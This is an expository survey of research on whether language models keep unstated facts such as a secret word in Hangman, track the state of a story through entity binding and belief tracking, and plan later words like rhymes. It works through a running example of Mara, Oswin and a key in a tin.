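With "reasoning kept", the model could see all its hidden reasoning from earlier turns. With "private notes", it had a short text that a separate step rewrote after each turn. One note listed the secret word ("puzzle"), the letters guessed and the lives remaining. The notes were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning.

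The results with notes also show that the models could follow the rules of Hangman. The same Qwen3 model passed 12% of the time with only the visible chat, and every time once the word was in a note. Qwen3 32B did badly at the medical exercise in all three conditions, and Baldelli and colleagues report that it strongly tended to give the illness away.

Four existing memory systems didn't help with Hangman, scoring between 0 and 14%. These systems save facts from the conversation and retrieve them later, so they stored entries such as the user's wish to guess "h". They couldn't save the secret word because it had never appeared in the conversation. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that such systems do no better than plain chat, although one of them, Mem0, scored 50% in the medical exercise with GPT-OSS 120B, compared with 26% for chat alone.

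GPT-OSS 20B failed because it usually answered no to every candidate, including the word it had revealed in the parallel copy. GPT-OSS 120B failed because it often answered yes to several words in Hangman. A tendency to answer no to any guess, like the one in the number game, would make a model fail this test even if it favoured a particular word. But that word wouldn't be controlling the model's answers, as a settled secret must.

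These failures don't follow from the theorem, because each model could have passed by always choosing the same word. When asked to reveal their secret, the models kept returning to the same few words, most often "planet" for GPT-OSS 120B, "python" for GPT-OSS 20B and "apple" for the larger Qwen3. But they didn't answer questions about those words consistently.

Baldelli and colleagues also pressed commercial chatbots to be completely honest about whether they had a word, and all of them eventually said they didn't. This is weak evidence that they had no word, because the request invited that answer and a chatbot's description of its own workings is just more generated text.

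### Unsaid words in the activations

The games test replies. It remains possible that a model's activations contain a particular word that the model hasn't written, and Gurnee and colleagues offer a way to look. Their *Jacobian lens* estimates which words a set of activations disposes the model to produce, either immediately or later on. For each layer they measured how a small change in h affects the final activations at that token and at later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts to get a matrix J. The scores for all the words in the vocabulary are then

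softmax(W_U norm(J h)),

where W_U is the part of the model that turns its final activations into scores for tokens. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate words that the model is ready to use from words that happen to come next in one text.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. At the colon just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps of this kind put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. So the activations held the answer and influenced what the model said. But the lens reading came only one step before the answer, so it doesn't show that the model had chosen soccer any earlier.

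In a second experiment, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting that hung crookedly on a wall. In the middle of "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange", sometimes with "lemon" close behind. Neither word was in the instruction or the sentence. Over many such trials, words related to the mental task appeared in the lens in a substantial fraction of cases when the model had the instruction and almost never when it didn't.

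This is good evidence that activations can contain things the text doesn't mention, but the model may not have selected an orange over, say, a lemon. When the model read a list of 80 animals, the lens soon showed nearly all of them, including those the model hadn't reached yet, so a word in the lens can come from the general topic.

The closest example of an unsaid fact being fixed in advance was found by accident, while the researchers were preparing the test with the implanted thought. Before implanting anything, they wrote the start of the model's reply, in which it claimed to have detected a thought. The most likely next word was "elephant". That word was also among the top words in the lens much earlier, at a comma in the user's message. So an unsaid word was present in the activations for the user's message, and the model was later inclined to name it.

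That match alone could be a coincidence, but other results suggest how an early word can affect a later one. Implanting a different word in the user's message usually changed the model's report. The researchers also found the 1% of attention heads, in the middle layers, that were best at copying such patterns between tokens. When they switched these heads off, the model reported the implanted word 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off the same number of random heads had no such effect.

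Transformers therefore have the mechanisms needed for unsaid facts to be a fixed function of the opening. The opening text can produce an unsaid word in the activations, and attention can retrieve that word many tokens later. None of these experiments required the model to choose something, answer several turns of questions about it and then reveal it. Models mostly failed at the games that did require this. The two sets of results are compatible because a word can be available at an early token without every later reply using it.

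### What it would take to settle what the key opens

A researcher could run a similar test on Mara's story by copying it at several points after she puts the key in the tin and asking the model, in each copy, what the key opens. If the model always answers the clock case, that could still be because a clock is the obvious choice at each point. The researcher should also add sentences that have nothing to do with the key, such as a description of the rain. If adding them changes the answer, the model hadn't settled what the key opens. In Luo and colleagues' games, questions that fitted the old item just as well as the new one were enough to change the model's choice.

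A researcher could then look for a representation of the clock case in the activations at the word "key" and swap it for one of a diary. If the swap changed the answer in every copy, something fixed at the start would be controlling the later text. In related experiments, researchers look for later events in a model's activations before the model writes them.

A writing program that keeps notes can meet this standard much more easily. Once it saves the entry about the clock case and includes it in the context each time, every continuation can agree with that entry. The program then does what the world-running claim requires, but only for the facts in its notes. If the notes don't mention what Oswin had in his other pocket, the model will make that up when the story needs it.

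## Whether models represent the state of the story so far

If a model tracks Mara's story, its activations should represent implied facts such as the empty tin, and what it writes should depend on those representations. Researchers have looked for such representations since 2021, at first with probes and later by tracing how individual attention heads move information from the text to the answer.

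### Beakers, chests and easy questions

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) starts with a scene much like Mara's, in which a player takes an old key from a chest and leaves the chest empty. It would make no sense for the player to then take an apple out of the chest, so the fact that the chest is empty would help a model continue such texts well.

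The researchers tested two transformers, BART and T5, on two kinds of text. Alchemy texts list the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions for pouring, draining and mixing them. TextWorld texts are transcripts of a simple adventure game with rooms, doors and containers. After training each model further to continue these texts, the researchers froze its weights and trained a linear probe to classify statements such as "the second beaker has 2 red" as true or false. In TextWorld the probe could also label a statement "unknown", the equivalent of an open fact, because a player who hasn't tried the old key in the door can't tell whether it fits.

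With T5, the probe got everything right for 75.5% of the beakers and for 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects in TextWorld, compared with 64.9% and 74.5% for an untrained network. It did much worse on complete situations, getting all seven beakers right 14.3% of the time and every fact about a TextWorld scene right 53.8% of the time.

Unlike the models described so far, BART and T5 have a separate part for reading, in which each token's activations can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The activations at a beaker's first mention can therefore reflect a later instruction to drain it, which is impossible in a model whose activations draw only on earlier tokens. In Alchemy, the researchers read the beaker's final contents from the activations at that first mention.

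The researchers also tested the model by changing its activations. They wrote two texts with the same seven beakers, one ending with an instruction that emptied the first beaker and the other with an instruction that emptied the second. They ran the model on the first text, but replaced its activations for the second beaker's description with those from a run on the second text. The combined activations represented both beakers as empty, which was not true in either text. If the model uses what the activations contain, it should write instructions that leave both beakers alone. T5 did so 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two texts with unaltered activations.

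Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalyzed the Alchemy probe's answers by difficulty. Li, Nye and Andreas had checked all seven beakers after every instruction, but an instruction changes at most two of them, so 62.7% of the beakers still had their original contents. Many others were empty, often because of an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker", which reveals the answer regardless of what the beaker held before. These easy cases made up 87.6% of the total. The probe was correct on 86.8% of them and on 3.1% of the rest.

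This result is damaging because only the remaining cases require combining the starting contents with what happened later. Kim and Schuster found similar problems in the paper's other experiments, though they left open whether the models lacked the ability or the set-up failed to reveal it.

The intervention is stronger evidence, but it has a related weakness. In each text, the instruction was to drain exactly as much as the beaker held. A model that only marked the beaker as "drained", without comparing the two amounts, would also have passed. The experiment does show that the activations at a description carry some information about later events, and that the model's output depends on it.

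### Boxes and tidy rooms

Kim and Schuster built a harder test, which several later studies have used. A text lists the contents of seven numbered boxes, then describes up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the", and its answer is correct only if it names every object in the box and no others.

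GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated each box's original contents. A version of GPT-3.5 did better, and was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box. Kim and Schuster compared six GPT models and found that those trained on large amounts of code did best, whether or not they were also trained on human feedback. They speculate that training on code helps models learn to track boxes because a program is hard to predict without tracking its variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) extended the test to models with downloadable weights from the Llama 2, DeepSeek and Gemma families. The smallest model that tracked boxes reliably had 7 billion weights and was trained on two trillion tokens of code.

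A list of operations on numbered boxes isn't much like a story, and most people would want to write the steps down to keep track. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, August 2026) used short scenes of someone tidying a room. In one, Mia puts a pen in a box, notices a coin in a drawer, moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts the wallet in the box. The question is where the coin is. The scenes had five levels of difficulty, from one object in one place to four objects in four places.

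The researchers recruited 48 people, who had up to 40 seconds to read each scene and 15 seconds to answer. After excluding anyone who scored under 50% on a task, they found an average accuracy of 75.3% when people had to name the place and 79.3% when they chose between two options. People did worse with more things to follow. When they had to name the place, accuracy fell from 87.2% at the easiest level to 65.0% at the fourth, the hardest they attempted. How recently the scene had mentioned the object made no significant difference.

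People chose between two options, and the models were tested on which of two continuations they gave the higher probability. In one, the character later picks the object up from where she left it, and in the other she picks it up from somewhere else, so guessing scores 50%. Accuracy in the Pythia family of models, released in 2023, rose from 53.5% at 70 million weights to 89.6% at 12 billion, and Drożdż and Heilbron report that the models match people starting at 410 million. Two much larger models from 2024, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, made almost no mistakes at any level.

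To test whether the models relied only on where objects usually go, such as keys in drawers, the researchers replaced the objects with invented words such as "pothlard", or with things nobody keeps in a basket, such as a volcano or happiness. The models assigned these texts far lower probabilities, but their accuracy stayed within three percentage points of their accuracy on the original texts, so they can't have been relying on those associations.

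The models could still have relied on something simpler than a model of the room. In the paper's example scenes, the answer is always the destination in the last sentence that names the object. For example, if Mia moves the coin to the basket and no later sentence mentions the coin, the answer is the basket. Someone who ignored the pen, the wallet and the drawer would still answer correctly, and the same rule works for a pothlard. The question about boxes is harder because the contents of a box depend on every operation on it. This difference in difficulty may explain much of the gap between 410 million weights and 7 billion.

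Objects in stories often move without being mentioned. If Oswin puts the key back in the tin and carries the tin up to the attic, the key is in the attic, even though it was last mentioned going into the tin. Kim and Schuster tested something similar by adding the operation "Move contents of Box N to Box M". GPT-3.5 beat a strong guessing baseline on texts that included this operation, but its advantage soon disappeared as the number of operations grew. When they trained T5 on texts of this kind, almost all its remaining mistakes were on questions that involved moving a box's contents.

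Models may have beaten people partly because a transformer can look back at every word, while the participants apparently answered from memory. Kim and Schuster argue that a fair comparison would let people reread the text after hearing the question, and report that they had no trouble with their own boxes task that way.

Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that no test of this type can show what happens inside a model. A model that updates a record of the room after each sentence can give the same answers as one that searches the text when the question arrives. Telling them apart requires looking at the activations.

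### How the key is tied to the tin

Suppose Mara puts the key in the tin and a letter in the drawer. A model has to connect the key with the tin and the letter with the drawer. The four words alone aren't enough, because they could also describe a key in the drawer and a letter in the tin. Researchers call this the *binding* problem. The pairings are new to this story, so the model must represent them in its activations.

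Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found one way that LLaMA and Pythia models track which attribute belongs to which entity. They worked mainly with a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Their texts say, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then ask for Bob's city. On their account, the model gives each pair a *binding ID*, a tag that depends on the pair's order in the text and not on its content. It adds one tag to the activations at both "Alice" and "France", and a different tag at "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer, it finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

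In symbols, with k for the number of the pair, the activations at a person e and a country a are

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k) and Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).

The f terms represent who or what the word refers to, and the b terms are the tags. In Mara's story, the key and the tin would share one tag, and the letter and the drawer would share another.

If this is right, it should be possible to exchange the tags without changing anything else. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two countries' tags by averaging over many texts, which cancels out the effects of the particular countries. They then added that difference to the activations at the first country and subtracted it at the second. The model's accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for one person and from 100% to 3% for the other, as expected if the model now paired Alice with Thailand. When they also exchanged the people's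 tags, so that the tags matched again, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Adding random vectors made almost no difference.

They also tested whether the tags were simply positions in the text by altering the part of the computation that encodes each word's position, so that the two people in effect changed places. The model's answers hardly changed. The tag comes from the order of the pairs, but the model then matches tags without using the positions again. Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task on which models bind in a different way, and later work suggests that the tags combine at least three kinds of signal.

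### Looking the key up

Prakash and colleagues (2024) traced how a model retrieves a tag in a version of the boxes task where nothing moves. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work and describes four groups of attention heads. Given the text "The key is in the tin, the letter is in the drawer. The tin contains the", the heads would work as follows.

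1. At the first "tin", heads in the early layers look back over the phrase and record where its object comes in the list, which is first.
2. At the second "tin", heads in the middle layers look back to the first one and copy that record.
3. At the final "the", further heads in the middle layers look back to the second "tin" and pick up the record from there.
4. Still at the final "the", heads in the later layers follow the record to "key" and raise its score as the next word.

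The third step passes a position in the list to the fourth, and the word "key" arrives only at the end. In 2025, Prakash and colleagues used stories about restaurants and found evidence of the same two stages in Llama-3-70B.

Tang and colleagues (May 2026) examined what happens when the contents change. They tested CodeLlama-13B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B, and did most of the detailed work on CodeLlama. If a later sentence puts a watch in the tin, CodeLlama retrieves the watch in much the same way as it retrieves the key. The heads that do the early steps are mostly different, but the same part of the activations carries the place in the list.

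### Updating or looking back

A model might record that the tin is empty as soon as Oswin takes the key, or compute this only when later text depends on it.

Tang and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the last token before the answer, the "the" in "Box 1 contains the". If the model kept an up-to-date record of all seven boxes, this would be a natural place to find it. One set of probes predicted which box held a given object, or that none did. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes in CodeLlama were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% for guessing. Other probes predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question, and were right nearly 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

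So by the time CodeLlama answers, it has worked out the contents of the box in question and not much about the others. The researchers also couldn't read a box's new contents from the model's representation of the sentence that had just changed them. They found no evidence that the model replays events in order within its layers, either. If it did, a box's earlier contents should show up in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. But the probes for both were most accurate at about the same depth, which suggests that the model gathers all the relevant events at once.

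On this evidence, the model works out what is in the tin when the next word depends on it, as it does after "Oswin shakes the tin. It". The model does this from the earlier sentences about the tin, such as "Oswin takes the key out of the tin", rather than from a stored fact that the tin is empty.

The evidence is limited because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. Looking for a complete record at a single token is also a demanding test, since attention can collect facts from many tokens and a model doesn't need to keep them all in one place. Finally, every operation in these texts names the object it affects, and Tang and colleagues suspect this makes a running record unnecessary. The result might be different for texts in which an operation affects an object without naming it, as when someone moves the tin with the key inside.

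Transformers can build up a state from a series of changes if the task requires it, as Li, Guo and Andreas showed in 2025 with small models they trained on sequences of rearrangements. Othello-GPT represents its whole board in its activations, presumably because any square may affect which moves come next. But most sentences in a story depend on only a few of its facts. Tang and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that language models tend to compute only what their current goal requires. A model that computes nothing about the tin until someone shakes it would be consistent with that finding.

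A model that works out the state of a story late could still be tracking it, just as a reader who turns back a page to check where the key went still understands the story. A better test than timing is whether the model's answer depends on the relevant parts of the story, which models do less well on.

### Taking things out

To leave the key out of its answer, a model needs some trace of the key's removal. Tang and colleagues found such a trace in CodeLlama and called it a *remove tag*. When a sentence says the key was taken out of the tin, the activations at the word "key" in that sentence carry a tag that means roughly "removed". When the model later lists what is in a container, the tag lowers the key's rank among the objects the model might name.

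The researchers erased the mark from the activations at the object's name, and the model began to list the removed object again. They then erased the corresponding information at the box's name, where a probe could read it even more accurately, but the model's answers didn't change. So CodeLlama has information about which box lost the object but relies instead on a mark that applies to the object whichever box it is in.

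This never matters in the boxes test, because there is only one object of each kind and every removal is real. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations in which it should matter. The table describes the situations using Mara's story and gives the share of texts in which the model wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
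| There is a key in the tin and another in the drawer. Oswin takes the key from the tin. What is in the drawer? | 56% | 27% |
| Oswin takes the key from the tin and puts it in the drawer. What is in the drawer? | 62% | 1% |
| The key is in the drawer. The text says that Oswin takes it from the tin. What is in the drawer? | 84% | 49% |

The last row is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because a sensible reader might decide that the writer had confused the tin with the drawer and conclude that the key is gone. The case with two keys is a fairer test, and even the larger model loses track of the second key about a quarter of the time. Erasing the mark restored the missing object in 73% of CodeLlama's failures with two keys, so the mark seems to be the main cause of those failures. Erasing it helped in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures with the key that Oswin put back, where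 the model also has to get the order of events right.

These models represent something about the story and use it, but the representation they use doesn't always change as the story does. If Oswin takes one key, for example, the other should stay where it was. Llama-3.1-70B's near-perfect score on the returned key suggests that larger models avoid some of these errors, and all three models date from 2023 or 2024. Models that reason in writing before they reply can also get around the problem by writing "the tin is empty" and reading it back.

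### What Mara thinks

Suppose Oswin took the key from the tin while Mara was out of the room, so she still thinks it is there. A model that represents the situation should represent her belief separately from the facts, and should be able to generate an explanation of how the two came to differ.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, published in June 2026, tested this on 192 short passages. In one, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two places:

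log₂(p(garage) / p(fridge)).

A score above zero is right if David missed the move. If he saw it, the score should be below zero.

They tested the OLMo 2 and Pythia models at many points in their training. The Pythia models and the smallest OLMo 2 stayed at chance. OLMo 2 13B did best, but at the end of the main stage of its training it recognised David's mistake only when the last sentence contained the word "thinks". With "goes to get" it did worse than chance, although further training improved this. "Thinks" also pushed it towards the garage even when David had watched Marta move the wine. The model seems to have learned that "thinks" often introduces a mistake, as it does in much fiction, which it could learn without following who saw what.

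The model's answers about Marta are more revealing. She moved the wine herself, so she knows where it is, yet the model favoured "garage" to complete "Marta thinks the wine is in the". It was also more inclined to predict that she would go to the garage when *David* had the false belief.

OLMo 2 13B did better on plain questions about where the wine was at the start and end, and who moved it to the fridge, than on questions about beliefs. It also learned to answer the plain questions earlier in training. But when asked who first put the wine in the garage, it kept favouring Marta. David expects to find the wine in the garage because he left it there. A model that got his belief right by following the events would also name David as the person who put it there, so OLMo 2 13B was probably combining separate cues to produce its answers.

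In the restaurant stories, which all followed one template, the larger Llama-3-70B found characters' beliefs by an orderly series of look-ups. The two results may differ because of model size, or because one question was familiar and the other awkward.

### Switching off the story

The experiments so far test for particular facts. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (October 2026), Liu, Joshi and colleagues look for whatever makes a model's text a story at all. They tested GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and rated texts from 1 to 5 on three qualities. *Agency* is how prominent the characters are and how much they act and respond. *Event sequencing* is how clearly events follow one another, and *world building* is how vivid a place the text creates.

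They mainly used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits a model's activations into a very large number of features, few of which are active at any one token. They selected features that were more active in texts with higher ratings and grouped them by the quality each tracked most closely. They then switched off one group at a time while the model wrote. The table shows how far the average ratings of Llama's stories fell.

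| Features switched off | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.38 | 2.02 | 1.57 |
| Event sequencing | 0.99 | 1.59 | 0.91 |
| World building | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about someone who swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls off. Without the agency features, it wrote instructions for repairing a bicycle. Without the event features, it still wrote about a boy with a flat tyre who wanted to go to the park, but the story barely progressed. Without the world-building features, it wrote a short story much as before.

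Switching off the agency or event features did the most harm to the corresponding quality, but switching off the world-building features had no such selective effect. The separation is only partial, because switching off the agency features hurt the sequence of events more than switching off the event features did. The groups in Llama were of similar size, so group size doesn't explain the weak effect of the world-building features. Many of the features are also hard to interpret, and the automatic descriptions of some mention only punctuation and the ends of sentences.

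The world-building rating measures how vividly a reader can imagine the setting, so the result is not evidence that models have no representation of a story's world. A story could score 5 for its description of Mara's kitchen and still have the key back in the tin on the next page with no explanation.

Another test comes closer to measuring the state of the story. The model reads four sentences and chooses the ending that makes sense, which usually depends on what the characters have done and why. Llama normally gets 85.0% of these right in English. Switching off all the story features together lowered its accuracy by 6.4 percentage points more than switching off the same number of random features, with no comparable drop on elementary science questions. The features therefore help Llama follow a story, but when it chooses a wrong ending, we can't tell whether it has lost track of the events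 or only of how stories usually end.

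## Whether models settle later events before writing them

A novelist might decide that Mara's key opens a clock case before writing that scene, and write the earlier scenes to lead up to it. Several research groups have looked for something similar in language models. Some report that models plan, but they use "plan" for claims of very different strength.

### Predictable, planned and settled

Suppose a model has just written that Oswin pockets the key, and a page later it writes that the key opens a clock case.

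The clock case was *predictable* if someone could have forecast it from the model's activations at the earlier point. A researcher could test this with a probe trained on many stories in which a key changes hands, but a successful probe wouldn't show that the model had chosen anything. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that writes the even numbers in order, starting from 0. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, but the task doesn't require planning.

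By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, the model *planned* the clock case if its activations represented the clock case in advance and that representation had two effects. In *forward planning*, the representation causes the model to write the later word. In *backward planning*, it also causes the model to write a context that prepares for the word, such as Oswin following a ticking sound into the hall. They add the second condition because of cases like "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin", but it would write "is" next either way. If the model planned the clock case in Mara's story, replacing its representation with one of a diary should therefore change both what the key opens and where Oswin looks, so that he searches a desk drawer instead of the hall.

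The clock case was *settled* if every continuation that reveals what the key opens names the clock case. If c is the context so far, this means that

P(clock case | c) = 1,

where P covers only continuations that reveal the answer. If a single continuation has the key open a diary, even after an added sentence about the rain, the matter was still open.

A model can plan a later event without that event being settled. For example, it may start writing towards a scene in which a key opens a clock, then sample a word that leads the story elsewhere. If the model always writes "clock" when it has to say what the key opens, the answer is settled, even if the model did not plan it by representing a clock beforehand.

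### An animal that hasn't appeared yet

*Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that models plan some features of their whole reply as soon as they have read the request. The researchers trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted several features of the coming reply, including its length, the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem, and the animal in a story.

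In the animal task, the prompt gave the first sentence of a simple story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal character. After an opening about a big car named Dependable, one model introduced a chatty parrot. The researchers discarded replies that named no animal, more than one animal, or an animal in the first two words. For each model, they kept equal numbers of replies for the four most common animals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights and the base models they were built from.

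The probes did better than guessing for both kinds of model, even when the researchers trained the probes on one collection of stories and tested them on another. In a further comparison of models with up to 72 billion weights, larger models gave better results than smaller ones from the same family.

Dong and colleagues also added examples that stopped a few tokens before the animal's name, where the answer should be easier to predict. In a separate experiment, they applied the probes at regular intervals between the start of the reply and the animal's name. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview, then focuses on the next few words, and returns to the animal as the text makes it more obvious.

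The high accuracy at the start may have a simpler explanation. If the first sentence mentions a pond, the animal is more likely to be a duck, and a probe can learn to detect the pond. Comparing the probe with random guessing doesn't rule this out. Testing on a second collection of stories doesn't either, because ponds make ducks more likely there too. A better comparison would be with a program that predicts the animal from the opening sentence alone.

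The models in this study also always wrote the most likely next token, so each prompt had only one possible reply. The prompt and the weights determined the animal from the start, even if the model had not yet represented it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that with random sampling, a probe may have to predict a range of outcomes, and they leave open whether the information they found affects what the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen don't accept that this information amounts to planning, for the same reason they reject evidence from probes in general.

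### Several events ahead

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison with the text, using whole stories. They asked four models with 24 to 32 billion weights to "Write a long story", 500 times each, with random sampling. GPT-6 Sol then marked the main events in all 2,000 stories.

An event had to meaningfully change the situation, so descriptions and minor actions didn't count. GPT-6 Sol gave each event one or more of three labels. *Internal* events change what a character thinks, feels or wants. *Social* events change a relationship or a social structure, and *world-state* events change the outside world, including who possesses what. Oswin taking the key is a world-state event. If Mara finds out and stops trusting him, that is both an internal and a social event.

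This produced 23,355 events, or nearly 12 per story. To check the marking, three people read 30 of the stories and judged the events alongside other passages, without knowing which were which. A majority accepted 91.9% of the marked events as main events. They also accepted 28.6% of the passages that described actions or small changes, so the distinction between main and minor events is fairly unclear.

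The researchers then trained linear probes on the activations at the end of each event to predict the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. They scored the probes by *average precision*. For social events, they ranked all the test points by how strongly the probe predicted a social event. For each actual social event, they calculated what share of the points ranked at least as high were social events, then averaged these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a constant guess scores the overall share of social events.

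The researchers compared the probes with predictors that used only the text of the story so far. A separate model, Gemini Embedding 2, turned the text into a list of 3,072 numbers, and they trained the same kind of probe on those numbers. The table gives the average score over the three labels for the next event.

| Model that wrote the stories | Constant guess | Whole text so far | Text in averaged chunks | Last three sentences | Activations |
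|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.472 | 0.572 | 0.611 | 0.622 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.430 | 0.575 | 0.602 | 0.609 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.473 | 0.673 | 0.660 | 0.653 | 0.754 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.567 | 0.590 | 0.656 |

Probes on the activations outperformed the text predictors for all four models. The probes predicted more than the next word, since consecutive events were on average 344 characters, or roughly 60 words, apart.

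The probes also predicted later events, reliably beating a constant guess for at least the next four events in every model and the next nine in Gemma, although Gemma's advantage shrank from 0.282 for the next event to 0.060 for the ninth. But from the second event onwards, the activations were no longer reliably better than the two main text predictors, the whole text and the averaged chunks. Most of the ability to predict these later events could therefore come from the situation the text describes. For example, if Mara and Oswin are in the middle of a quarrel, a careful reader could also predict that a social event is likely soon.

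The advantage at the next event is harder to explain away, but it doesn't mean that the activations contain something absent from the text. The model computes them from the text, so a better text predictor might close the gap, as Jung and colleagues point out. The result does suggest that the model has already partly turned the story so far into information about what comes next. That information may be there because it helps with the current sentence, and predict the next event only as a side effect.

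The probes also predict only the type of event. A probe that predicts a social event after the theft can't distinguish a story in which Mara accuses Oswin from one in which she forgives him. Predicting the type of event therefore doesn't show that the model has settled what will happen.

### Making a story more social

To see whether this information could affect the story, Jung and colleagues took the direction that the probe used for social events and added it to the activations, or subtracted it, at every token of a new story. In symbols,

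h′ = h ± αv,

where v is the direction, scaled to length one, and α is the strength. They wrote 100 stories with OLMo under each condition. At the second-highest of six strengths, adding the direction raised the average share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24 points. At the highest strength the changes were 26 and 33 points, but seven of the 100 stories with the added direction contained no events at all. Adding a random direction at these strengths lowered the share by 7 to 8 points, so the direction of the change matters.

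The same method failed in Gemma, even though Gemma's probes were the most accurate of the four. In a smaller trial with 30 stories per condition, no strength both raised and lowered the share of social events as intended. At the two highest strengths, every story with the direction added or subtracted broke down.

Even the success in OLMo is limited evidence of planning. Jung and colleagues changed the activations throughout each story, which may have made OLMo write more about relationships in general, much as a request for a family drama would. To test for planning, researchers would need to change the activations once, at the end of one event, and check whether the next event changed. Jung and colleagues say their experiment doesn't establish planning.

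### A rhyme before the line

The clearest evidence that a model can plan comes from rhyming couplets, where the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

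They then suppressed the feature for "rabbit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The earlier part of the line also changed, from a comparison with a starving animal to "a powerful habit". When they suppressed the feature for the rhyme, the line ended with "jaguar". The representation of "rabbit" therefore affected both the final word and the words before it, as Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions require.

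Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tested how general this kind of planning is. They looked for features that promote a word the model will write later, then suppressed those features at an earlier token. They counted the model as planning only if the suppression changed the next token, changed at least one token on the way to the later word, and removed the later word from the output. If suppressing the features had an effect only just before the later word, they called it improvisation.

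Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, followed the same line about the carrot with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The rhyme is good, but no group of features met the researchers' conditions for planning. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where clues about sound and about compulsion ("had to grab") combined to select the word. A reader couldn't tell from the two couplets that only one model had planned.

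They also examined 60 short programming tasks that the chat version of Gemma-2-2B could solve. The model planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the results for the rest were unclear. In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second item. The model wrote a comma after the list's name because it was already representing the "1" it would need eight tokens later to pick out the second item. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed. They excluded cases where the later word was already in the prompt, because a feature for such a word may only reflect that the model has read it. This answers the worry about the pond more directly than a probe can, but it also leaves out plans that reuse a word from the prompt.

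### When the information goes unused

Rhymes also show that probes can be misleading. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In ordinary text, a probe for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, and in the largest model of each family a probe at the line break could predict it fairly well. So models don't always carry information about distant tokens, but having to complete a couplet seems to make them do so.

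Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line took the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, though they used only five pairs of couplets, so the true figure could plausibly be from 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement had almost no effect, although the probe had also found the rhyme at the line break in these models. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did change their rhymes. They apparently get the rhyme from that word when the next word has to rhyme, much as CodeLlama works out a box's contents only when the next word depends on them.

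Size alone doesn't explain the difference. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that changing the activations at the line break can change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, one feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the break after the first line, when the next line still has to rhyme, but not at the break after the second. A similar feature in Llama isn't active at line breaks.

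Hanna and Ameisen found a partial form of planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights. When they pushed the larger models towards a new rhyme at the end of the first line, the models produced it about 40% of the time, so there was some forward planning. To test for backward planning, in which the rhyme shapes the words before it, they removed the last word from these new lines and checked whether the rest suited the new rhyme better than the original line did. It was only slightly better, if at all.

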